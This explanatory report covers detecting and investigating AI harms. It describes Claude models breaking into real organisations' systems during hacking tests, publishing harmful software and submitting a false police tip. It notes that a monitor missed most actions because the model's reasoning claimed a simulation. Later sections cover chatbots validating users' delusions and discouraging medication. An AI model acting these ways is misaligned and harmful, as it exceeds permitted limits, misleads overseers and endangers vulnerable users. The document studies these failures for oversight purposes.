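Other tools are designed for agent transcripts, which can run to thousands of actions. Docent, which the nonprofit Transluce released in 2025, lets a researcher ask a question in plain language about a set of transcripts. An AI model then looks for the answer in each one and groups what it finds.

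### Named behaviours and unusual ones

To search for a named behaviour, a reader, usually an AI model, checks every transcript against a definition of it. This can find very rare cases, because one matching transcript is enough. Suppose six transcripts in 140,000 contain the behaviour, and the reader flags all six, plus one in a thousand of the rest. People then have about 146 transcripts to check, which they can do in a few days. However, the search will miss any behaviour that the definition doesn't cover.

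Staff can search for unusual transcripts without first defining the failure they are looking for. Suppose they can read 1,000 of a week's million transcripts, and a failure that nobody has described occurs in one in 10,000. If they choose transcripts at random, they have about a 10% chance of seeing even one case. If they use software that scores transcripts for strangeness, and failing transcripts become 50 times as likely to be chosen, they can expect to see five. They still have to recognise those five among 995 unusual but harmless transcripts, such as those of people writing poems in Morse code.

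The table shows what each kind of search would probably do with four failures.

| Failure | Search for a named behaviour | Search for anything unusual |
|---|---|---|
| False refund promise | Finds it if the reader has the shop's refund policy | Misses it, because it looks like good service |
| Research agents leaving each other messages | Finds it once somebody has described it | Finds it if agents on this task normally only read |
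| Flattery in most replies | Finds it, and can compare its rate with the old version's | Misses it unless last month's replies are the standard |
| Real break-in during a hacking test | Finds it if the reader knows which systems are off limits | Misses it, because the test is full of break-ins |

Agent logs allow a simpler search for unusual behavior because they list separate actions. If 10,000 agents on a task have only ever read web pages, software can raise an alarm the first time one of them sends something. This requires no AI model and no theory of what might go wrong. It works best on narrow tasks, because agents with broad tasks often take new actions, and each one would raise an alarm.

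### Anthropic looks for more cases

The fullest public example of case finding in AI records is Anthropic's search of transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic began the search on 23 July 2026, two days after the disclosure, looking for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed.

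Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In each incident, Claude's exercise was to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, and Claude broke into real organisations' systems. In one case it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another it published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran the software within about an hour.

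The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before it was detected. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything. The registry's own security software had removed the harmful package, but this did not lead anyone to the AI model behind it. An open reporting scheme would have received no reports of these incidents, because nobody knew about them.

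The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for months. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A 5% sample would have had about a 26% chance of including any of the six runs. The reviewer, human or automated, would then have had to recognise that the target was real.

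The July search also missed some transcripts. To save time, the company had used AI agents to choose which test runs to examine, and the agents overlooked a set that also had internet access. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, staff found these runs in August while collecting material for METR's planned independent investigation. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of another Claude model had kept trying to complete an impossible task and broken into an outside system. The detection lag for that incident was about seven months.

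The reader missed this transcript because it never received it. Anyone running a similar search should therefore first list every place that might hold relevant records and have someone else check the list. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office had already complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about which periods, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents.

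Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training records and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude read in the second stage. This search found the same four incidents, and Anthropic says it found no others as severe or worse.

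Finding all four known cases again is somewhat reassuring, but a search that detects only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four cases also resembled each other, as all came from tests built by the same outside company, Irregular.

### A second look at the explanation

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty setup. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the company took this as evidence of what Claude believed. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

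The company later ran experiments on the transcripts. Investigators restarted a model from a chosen point in the log, changed the evidence it saw, and counted how often it continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the harmful software, continued even when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the investigators showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of output from the log, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

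A different model, Claude Opus 4.7, had written that its target was a real company. When given further evidence of this, it still engaged with the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without it. A notice on the system prohibiting access lowered the figure to about 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. This model's mistake was mostly about permission, so teaching it to recognise real systems would not have helped much.

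A third model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. Anthropic cited this in July as a reason for cautious optimism, but in reruns from that point in the attack, the same model usually continued. Its good behaviour may have been luck, which a single transcript could not have shown.

Anthropic now blames two faults in the models as well as the setup. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic says neither is a new kind of failure, since it had described milder examples before. But it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. The incidents were therefore closer to a known failure in a new setting, though Anthropic had not closely measured the biased reasoning until it investigated them.

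### Forms on live websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds, including getting around restrictions on data and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The forms included the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. One of the pages was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips, so Claude made up a tip and sent it. The police system marked it as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators.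 Anthropic found the tip 72 days later.

As on the German wiki, an outsider's system had classified the first sign as a familiar nuisance. The police department had no reason to suspect that a vague, anonymous tip came from an AI test.

The July review covered only cybersecurity tests, so it could not have found the tip. The wider scan included many other tests, and Anthropic announced its result less than three weeks before finding the tip. The tip does not contradict that announcement, because Anthropic had said only that there were no other cases of similar or worse severity, and it considers the forms much less serious than the break-ins. But a reader in early September could easily have taken the announcement to mean that nothing else had happened.

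*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that 19 of the 20 visa applications dated from August. By then Anthropic was already searching for break-ins and adding new monitors. It has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It has also built tools that block every case it described, but it designed them after seeing those cases.

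### When the reader shares the blind spot

People cannot read this many transcripts. At ten minutes each, the 9.2 million in the second stage would take about 960 people working full time for a year. Companies therefore have little choice but to let AI models do most of the reading, and these models can make the same mistakes as the models whose transcripts they review.

Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the break-ins. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When investigators removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

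Monitors should sometimes see the model's reasoning. In the case of the model that stopped, Anthropic found that the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written that it had caused harm, because the actions alone did not look harmful enough. A developer could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and send people the transcripts on which the two runs disagree. A monitor from another company might also help, although developers train their models in similar ways.

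Human reviewers can also miss problems. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some training tasks that models could cheat on, but staff wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

Reviewers also have many real cases to get through. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. This total includes failed attempts and tests that companies designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it is a poor measure of harm. But staff who review thousands of sandbox escapes are likely to file a strange one with the others.

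The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops, which included about 200 outside experts. One of its open questions is how to balance automated monitoring with human checks. The report lists tracking unforeseen outputs as one of three reasons to monitor AI systems after release, but its six categories of monitoring mostly cover properties that someone has chosen beforehand, such as whether the system still works as intended or follows the rules. An organisation that assigned one team to each category could still have nobody responsible for anything that fits none of them.

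### Failures that leave no usable record

Anthropic could look back to January because it generally stores its benchmark test records. If it had kept them for only 30 days, as is usual for customers' conversations, a search begun on 23 July would have reached back only to 23 June and missed any case from April.

To search further back without storing people's private information for years, a developer could delete each conversation and keep its summary. It could still count how often people discussed refunds last spring. But the summariser's questions were written before anyone knew about the failure, so the summaries may lack the relevant detail. To look for that detail, the developer would still need to keep a random sample of full transcripts long-term.

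With open-weight models, any records are scattered among the companies and individuals who run them. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure and a lack of information sharing among the obstacles to monitoring, and both problems are extreme for open models. Companies that host these models for others could search their own logs, using a shared definition of the failure supplied by an outside body. They would then need to exchange only counts and short descriptions, not conversations.

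Researchers can also ask users for their transcripts. The WildChat project collected a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share them. These people are probably not typical users, and few of them will discuss their most private problems in a conversation they know strangers will read.

Other harms appear only after the conversation ends. A person who takes bad medical advice may never tell the chatbot what happened. Someone who has developed a delusion may write about it calmly and at length, while a relative or psychiatrist sees that the person has stopped sleeping. To find such cases, investigators must start from records of what happened to people, as Danish researchers did when they searched psychiatric patients' clinical notes for mentions of chatbots.

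## From first report to established harm, with chatbot-related delusions as the worked case

When a psychiatrist reports that a patient became deluded while using a chatbot, someone has to test whether the chatbot contributed. Investigators usually begin with a provisional case definition, search for more people who fit it, and describe them as a case series. They then compare these people with similar people who stayed well, and judge whether the suspected cause explains the difference.

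A delusion is a false belief that a person holds despite clear evidence against it. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions and hallucinations. The chatbot reports rarely mention hallucinations. Some of the patients had mania, a state of high energy, racing thoughts and little sleep that can also bring on delusions.

Delusions have many causes and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so delusions and chatbot use will often coincide by chance. The steps from first report to established harm are easier to follow in an older case with a much rarer illness.

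### Eight patients and a pregnancy drug

In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. Between 1966 and 1969 the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst treated several young women at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston for vaginal cancer, mostly a rare type called clear-cell adenocarcinoma. Before 1966 the hospital had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. At follow-up appointments, Herbst learned that the patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant.

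*Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer, 1971) tested the link in eight patients, seven of them from Herbst's original series. For each patient, the researchers found four women without the cancer who were born at the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed all 40 mothers about drugs, bleeding, smoking, X-rays and earlier miscarriages. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, compared with none of the other 32.

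Eight cases were enough because the contrast was so sharp. In seven of the groups of five mothers, exactly one had taken DES. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, that mother was equally likely to be any of the five, so the chance that she was the patient's mother was 1/5. The chance of this happening in all seven groups was

(1/5)⁷ = 1/78,125

Even three such groups would have given a probability of 1 in 125.

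The low probability rules out chance but not confounding by indication, in which the reason for prescribing a drug causes the harm attributed to it. The patients' mothers had also had more bleeding and more earlier miscarriages, the usual reasons for prescribing DES, so the troubled pregnancies might have caused the cancer instead of the drug. Herbst and his colleagues found that the cancer was more strongly linked to DES than to bleeding and miscarriages, which favoured the drug as the explanation.

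The study also did not establish how many exposed daughters would fall ill. A product can cause nearly all cases of a rare harm without harming most of its users. When the researchers looked at the records of 675 women who had taken DES at another Boston hospital, they found only one case of the cancer.

The US Food and Drug Administration banned DES in pregnancy in 1971. Further case finding supported the link. Herbst (1972) had pregnancy histories from 66 patients' mothers. Of these mothers, 49 had taken DES or a related drug, nine had taken unidentified drugs for bleeding or earlier pregnancy loss, and eight had taken neither. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) used cancer registries covering the US population and found higher rates among women born in the DES era than among those born earlier.

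### A definition that leaves out the suspect

Herbst and his colleagues defined a case by the cancer alone, so the eighth patient counted even though her mother had not taken DES. If they had required exposure to DES, all the patients would have been exposed by definition, and comparing their exposure with that of other women could not have shown whether DES was associated with the cancer.

Definitions of chatbot harm usually include chatbot use, which helps people find cases but makes the definitions unsuitable for testing cause. In the Danish search of psychiatric notes, assessors looked for chatbot use that "potentially contributes to psychopathology". Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use the term for cases in which sustained interaction with AI occurs alongside new or stronger delusions.

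An investigator could therefore write two definitions. The one for finding cases might be "a new or clearly worse delusion in someone who used a chatbot in the previous three months". A case could count as possible if only a relative describes it, probable if a clinician has examined the patient, and confirmed if a transcript also shows the chatbot endorsing the belief. The definition for testing cause might be "a first hospital admission for delusions", whether or not the patient had used a chatbot.

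The definition also has to be neither too narrow nor too broad. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) warn that the label "AI psychosis" could draw attention away from other harms, such as a chatbot endlessly reassuring someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. People also use the label too broadly, applying it to ordinary heavy use or to a chatbot's mistakes. It may also change what patients report, because someone who has read about AI psychosis may come to interpret their own experience that way. The paper calls for psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have had such episodes to agree on a working definition.

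### The first chatbot cases

In August 2023, before any cases had been published, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to them. He had tried the chatbots himself and had what he called a gut feeling, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Users, and especially their relatives, then wrote to him about cases, and in 2025 newspapers and magazines described people who had developed severe delusions during long chatbot conversations. Some of these people died. Østergaard said he was "quite certain" that chatbots were a cause but called his opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone tested it. He proposed case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments.

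His warning did not lead quickly to tests. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier evaluations of how chatbots respond to delusions, none from before 2025. So although one psychiatrist had predicted the failure, it was probably still unprecedented in the sense used here.

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published one of the first detailed clinical cases. A 26-year-old American woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. She had gone 36 hours without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant. GPT-4o's replies included a warning that it could not replace her brother, but also a claim that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and the words "You're not crazy." She was in a psychiatric hospital a few hours later.

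Case reports from 2026 add other circumstances and more possible causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. In the transcript of a long chat that he gave his doctors, ChatGPT told him to get enough sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but it also praised his "billion-pound brain" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode.

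*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a family history of mood disorder, probably had a viral infection, and had been drinking high-caffeine energy drinks. Doctors later diagnosed her with bipolar disorder.

The case of a Danish student in his twenties is harder to explain in these ways, since he had no personal or family history of mental illness and had taken no drugs. He was under stress, with a thesis to finish and serious illness in his family. Over some weeks of intense use, ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he belonged to a secret movement that could predict the stock market. His doctors diagnosed a manic episode, though first episodes often occur in the twenties without any chatbot use.

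His case nearly went unrecorded. He had mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but nobody followed it up. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about chatbot-related delusions that said the reporters had found no cases in Denmark, and he contacted the newspaper. His psychiatrist then read the chat log, which showed how grandiose his beliefs had been and settled which of two diagnoses was right.

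### Searching for more cases

*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* describes the Danish record search by Østergaard and two colleagues, which covered 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched 10,712,856 clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings generated by ChatGPT, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two assessors read the notes and judged that chatbots might have harmed 38 patients, 11 of them through delusions. They also found 32 patients who appeared to be using chatbots constructively, for example to ease loneliness or understand their symptoms.

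Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, which is not an incidence because the researchers did not know how many patients used chatbots or how many of those users became worse over a given time. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbot use. If one in five patients used a chatbot, there were about 10,800 users, and staff recorded chatbot use in the notes for barely 1% of them.

The search also doesn't establish that chatbots caused the harm, because nobody knows how the 38 patients would have fared without one. Staff are more likely to write about a chatbot when it seems to be part of the problem, so we can't infer from 38 patients harmed and 32 helped that harm is more common than benefit.

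Mentions of chatbots became more frequent over the study period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of this rise to greater awareness among staff, but he suspects that most cases were never recorded in the notes.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter entry criteria to the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. It included only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and notes mentioning AI, which left 73 people. Chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 17 had used AI for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

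Seventeen of the 28 patients with apparent harm (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users (18%). The researchers suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. But doctors probably take a fuller history in a first episode, when they don't yet know the cause, so they may have been more likely to notice the patient's chatbot use.

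The study also found that 24 of the 28 harmful interactions were documented after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The period after its release made up more than half of the study, and chatbot use was growing throughout, so the timing alone doesn't show that the model's known flattery was to blame.

Looking for cases outside hospitals brings in people who never saw a psychiatrist, but makes the sample less typical. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports to a support group, the Human Line Project. About half came from the affected people and half from relatives, partners, friends or others. Raters found delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The raters agreed only moderately on whether a delusion was present (Cohen's kappa of 0.52), because many accounts were too short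 to show how firmly the person held the belief.

The most common theme, found in 47 of the 102 reports, was that the AI was conscious. The form for relatives asked directly whether the person had said this, which may have made the theme look more common than it was.

In the reports that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o and gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. But the support group started its survey in August 2025, soon after the first wave of press coverage, and people are more likely to report something recent. Morrin and colleagues therefore treat the dates as a preliminary signal.

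A smaller series has much better evidence of what the chatbots wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the series can show how such conversations develop but not how common they are.

### Finding someone to compare

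OpenAI's data cover the most people. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Shah and Morrin point out that the estimate came from automated analysis and was not peer reviewed.

This figure could arise even if ChatGPT had harmed no one. Suppose 0.3% of its 800 million weekly users, or 2.4 million people, have a psychotic illness for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The whole 560,000 could then come from fewer than a quarter of them showing signs in their chats. Bergson and colleagues say that their prevalence of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's evidence, but the two figures measure different things. Theirs is the share of a hospital's mental health patients with documented harm over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of users showing signs of illness in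 one week, whatever the cause.

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) does have a comparison group. It reports a survey of 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25, which used a standard questionnaire to identify those at higher risk of psychosis. The higher-risk group was no more likely than the others to have tried a chatbot. Among those who had tried one, 22% of the higher-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the others. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't show whether heavy use raises the risk or people at risk become heavy users.

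A study like Herbst's would be harder with chatbots because so many people use them. With DES, seven of eight was decisive because almost nobody else had taken the drug. Suppose seven of eight patients with new delusions had used a chatbot. If 70% of similar healthy people also use one, a random group of eight of them would include at least seven users about 26% of the time.

Investigators could narrow the exposure to something less common, such as chatting for more than two hours a night or using a particular model version with memory switched on. They could then compare people admitted with a first delusion to others of the same age and sex from the same area. With the patients' consent, timestamps in their chat logs would help show whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first. The logs would be better than memory, since a family looking for an explanation may remember chatbot use that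 another family has forgotten.

A longitudinal study would go further by measuring people's symptoms and chatbot use repeatedly, starting before anyone falls ill. In October 2026 Bergson and colleagues were still calling for prospective studies that include chat logs.

### Three other explanations

Chatbots may supply the content of delusions without causing them. Patients have long believed that radios or televisions were sending them messages, and *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes people who thought their smartphones were reading their minds. Somebody who would have become psychotic anyway might now talk about ChatGPT. But unlike a television, a chatbot answers the user, and *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* argues that it can help build a delusion by responding to each new idea. The transcripts show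 chatbots doing this, but they don't show whether the person would have recovered sooner without the replies.

If chatbots only change the content of delusions, the total number of people with new psychosis should stay the same. This is hard to test because in a city with 250 new cases a year, chance alone typically moves the count by about 16. If chatbots caused ten extra cases, the rise would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, as the extra heart attacks from rofecoxib were in each doctor's practice.

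The second explanation is that illness leads people to chatbots. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly, avoid friends and want to discuss a strange idea at three in the morning. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider this as plausible as the reverse, and add that both could happen in the same person. Even if the illness comes first, talking to the chatbot could turn a mild suspicion into a firm belief.

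Third, publicity raises the number of recorded cases even if nothing else has changed. Once newspapers have described chatbot-related delusions, doctors ask about chatbots and patients mention them. In the Danish student's case, this led to the discovery of something doctors had overlooked. To measure the effect of publicity, a hospital could ask every new psychiatric patient the same questions about chatbot use from a fixed date. Any later rise would then be less likely to reflect changes in who gets asked.

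### Judging the cause

In *The Environment and disease* (1965), the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out nine considerations for deciding whether an association is causal. Meeting a set number of them does not establish causation. Thomley, in *Bradford Hill Criteria*, quotes his warning that significance tests cannot answer the causal question, though they can help judge the role of chance. The table applies his considerations to DES and to chatbot-related delusions.

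| Consideration | What it asks | DES and vaginal cancer | Chatbots and delusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | How big is the difference between exposed and unexposed people? | 7 of 8 patients' mothers had taken it, against 0 of 32 others | No good comparison yet |
| Consistency | Do different investigators find it in different places? | Later series and national registries agreed | Similar cases in several countries, but found in ways that favour them |
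| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one particular harm? | One rare type of cancer at an unusual age | Delusions have many causes |
| Timing | Did the exposure come first? | Certainly, since it came before birth | Often unclear |
| Dose | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Doses varied widely among the patients' mothers | Heavy use goes with higher risk, but the direction is unknown |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | The drug might alter the fetus's developing tissue | Agreement and praise might strengthen a false belief |
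| Coherence | Does it fit what else we know? | Doctors rarely saw this cancer in young women before DES | It fits with known flattery, but a rise in psychosis overall is unproven |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the harm? | No trial set out to test for this cancer | Tests of chatbots' replies, but not yet of whether people fall ill |
| Analogy | Has something similar caused harm? | Thalidomide also harmed babies before birth | One person can pass a delusion to another |

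On this evidence, chatbots can clearly reinforce a delusion in conversation, and they have probably made some patients worse. It is much less certain that they cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, and nobody yet knows how often they do.

Doctors have a further kind of evidence when a harm is reversible. If a rash fades after a patient stops taking a drug, that supports the suspicion that the drug caused it. The case becomes much stronger if the rash returns when the patient takes the drug again. Drug safety specialists call these observations dechallenge and rechallenge. They are of little use for a cancer that appears twenty years after exposure, but they could help investigate delusions.

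So far, too many things have changed at once to isolate the chatbot's effect. The woman in Pierre's report had gone back to ChatGPT when she relapsed three months after her first admission, but she had also stopped her antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. By then ChatGPT was running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her new delusions had arisen largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues say this supports the view that the chatbot's role might be coincidental.

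Evidence from stopping chatbot use has the same problem. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose chatbot encouraged him to skip his antipsychotic. His doctors switched him to monthly injections, and he agreed to limit his chatbot use. He improved over about three months, but the injections alone could explain this. If they do, the chatbot may still have harmed him by keeping him off his medicine, which would be a different failure from strengthening his delusions.

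Doctors can't ethically send a recovered patient back to a chatbot to see whether the delusions return. Investigators can, however, send the patient's messages.

### Running the conversation again

People investigating an AI failure can restart the model from the same point in a transcript as often as needed, as Anthropic's investigators did after the break-ins. After recovering, the patient in Shah and Morrin's report tried a simple version of this. He gave the same prompt to a different language model and received a suggestion to speak to a doctor or other health professional.

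A single try is weak evidence because a model's replies vary. If a model endorses a delusion in 30% of runs, one rerun will look harmless 70% of the time. An investigator should therefore do the following:

1. Restore the original conditions as closely as possible, including the model version, system prompt, memory and earlier messages.
2. Run the same message at least 100 times and count the harmful replies.
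3. Change one factor, such as removing the memory, and run it another 100 times.
4. Restore that factor and change another.
5. Repeat the original test on older and newer versions.

If 30 of 100 replies are harmful with memory and 10 of 100 without it, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so the memory very probably affected the replies. Doctors can't run a comparable test on a patient, because they can't repeat the same week 200 times and change only how much the patient slept.

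DelusionEval applies this idea to many conversations. Moore and colleagues took 589 stretches of real conversations from 18 people who had reported harm. They stopped each conversation at every user message, had another model write the next reply, and used a grading model to check whether that reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. Delusion-related behaviour appeared in 86% of the original replies, about 70% of replies from the worst newly tested model, a version of Grok, and 16% of replies from GPT-5.4.

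When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A safety test that uses only the last few messages could therefore underestimate the failure rate.

Other experiments help to explain why. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled how users and chatbots influence each other, and found that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies was the strongest influence sustaining delusional content. This suggests a test in which investigators keep the user's messages but replace the chatbot's earlier replies with neutral ones. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that making the chatbot's replies take account of signs of delusion in the user's messages substantially weakened the escalation.

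Researchers can also write the user's side of the conversation in advance. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave several models the same script, in which a user's delusion grows and comes to include the AI itself. A fixed script makes the models easier to compare, but a real user would react to what each model wrote.

### What can spoil a rerun

The model itself may be the hardest condition to restore. Developers retire old versions, and the model available to outsiders through a developer's programming interface may differ from the one the patient used in the app. When Moore and colleagues reran the conversations on GPT-4o, delusion-related behaviour fell from 86% to 50%, even though GPT-4o had written most of the original replies.

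The researchers suggest that differences in the system prompt, memory or exact version may account for some of the gap between the original and rerun rates. But they had also deliberately selected harmful stretches of conversation, which alone would produce a gap. If a model endorses delusions half the time, and researchers keep only the conversations in which it does, the original rate will be 100% and the rerun rate 50%, even with an identical model. To avoid this, investigators should compare reruns with other reruns, not with the transcript that first caught their attention.

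A second difficulty is that the harmful reply may depend on months of earlier chats, or on details the chatbot has stored about the user. Shah and Morrin had the transcript of one long discussion but could not rule out that the patient had asked for enthusiastic support in another chat. Moore and colleagues kept most of their tests to 20 messages, partly because they could not reliably remove personal details from longer histories. A developer could run the full history on its own computers and share only the counts with outside investigators, but the investigators would then have to trust the developer's work.

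Models may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. To anonymise conversations, DelusionEval replaced real names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles. These look odd in a casual chat and might have revealed to the model that it was being tested. Researchers could check for this by inserting the same kind of names into ordinary conversations and seeing whether the model's replies change.

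DelusionEval also takes the user's messages from the original transcript, so a new model's good reply at message 200 cannot change what the user says at message 201. The new model has to continue from the old model's replies, even though its own replies might never have led the conversation to that point. The results are therefore more useful for comparing how models respond to a crisis than for predicting how many crises each would help to create.

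### From replies to people

Reruns can establish why a chatbot wrote something, but not how the reply affected the reader. Hill thought the decisive question was whether changing the exposure changes how often the harm occurs. A developer could test this by releasing a version it expects to be safer to a random group of users first.

Suppose 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users receive such a version. At the rate OpenAI reported, about 28,000 of these 40 million people would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. Chance would typically move that number by about 170, so even a 2% fall, or 560 people, would probably be detectable. Random assignment would also address all three rival explanations.

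The measurement is the weak point, because users who dislike a less flattering chatbot may confide in it less or move to a competitor. The signs would then become rarer in the logs even if nobody's health had improved. The developer would need to follow a sample of users in both groups, including those who leave, and ask about sleep, symptoms and hospital admissions.

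## Deciding when to act, and judging whether the surveillance works

A trial like that could take a year, and people would keep using the chatbot in the meantime. Whoever runs the surveillance has to choose a response before the evidence is complete. They can keep watching, warn users, restrict the product or withdraw it.

### Choosing a response

Suppose the shop has had a few complaints about false refund promises and does not yet know whether its chatbot is at fault. If it is, the promises cost customers £10,000 a week. The shop's options might look like this:

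| Response | What the shop does | Weekly cost to the shop | Harm prevented if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Waits for more complaints | £0 | None |
| Warn | Adds a notice that only staff can approve refunds | £100 | 50% |
| Restrict | Sends all refund questions to staff | £400 | 95% |
| Withdraw | Switches the chatbot off | £2,000 | 100% |

Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right. The expected weekly benefit of a response is

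p × £10,000 × (share of harm prevented) − cost

A warning is better than waiting if p is above 2%, and restricting the chatbot is better than a warning if p is above about 7%. Withdrawal is never the best choice here, because even if p were 100%, the shop would gain £8,000 a week by withdrawing the chatbot and £9,100 by restricting it. If withdrawal were the only alternative to waiting, the shop should wait until p reached 20%. A narrow restriction lets people act on much weaker evidence, so developers have good reason to build ways to switch off one tool or feature at a time.

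These thresholds are lower when the harm is more severe. If the false promises cost customers ten times as much, a warning is worthwhile above 0.2% and a restriction above 0.7%, and withdrawal becomes the best choice above 32%.

Whether people can undo a mistake also matters. The shop can repay its customers later, but nobody can reverse a death. A pause is easier to undo, and American agencies lifted the one on Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after ten days. Waiting also does more damage when a harm spreads quickly. If the harm doubles every week, the total after four weeks is 15 times the first week's harm, compared with four times if it stays level.

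The harm from a false alarm depends on what people lose. Newlinds could stop his hospital using thalidomide after three births because patients could manage without that sedative. But withdrawing a vaccine can leave children exposed to the disease it prevents.

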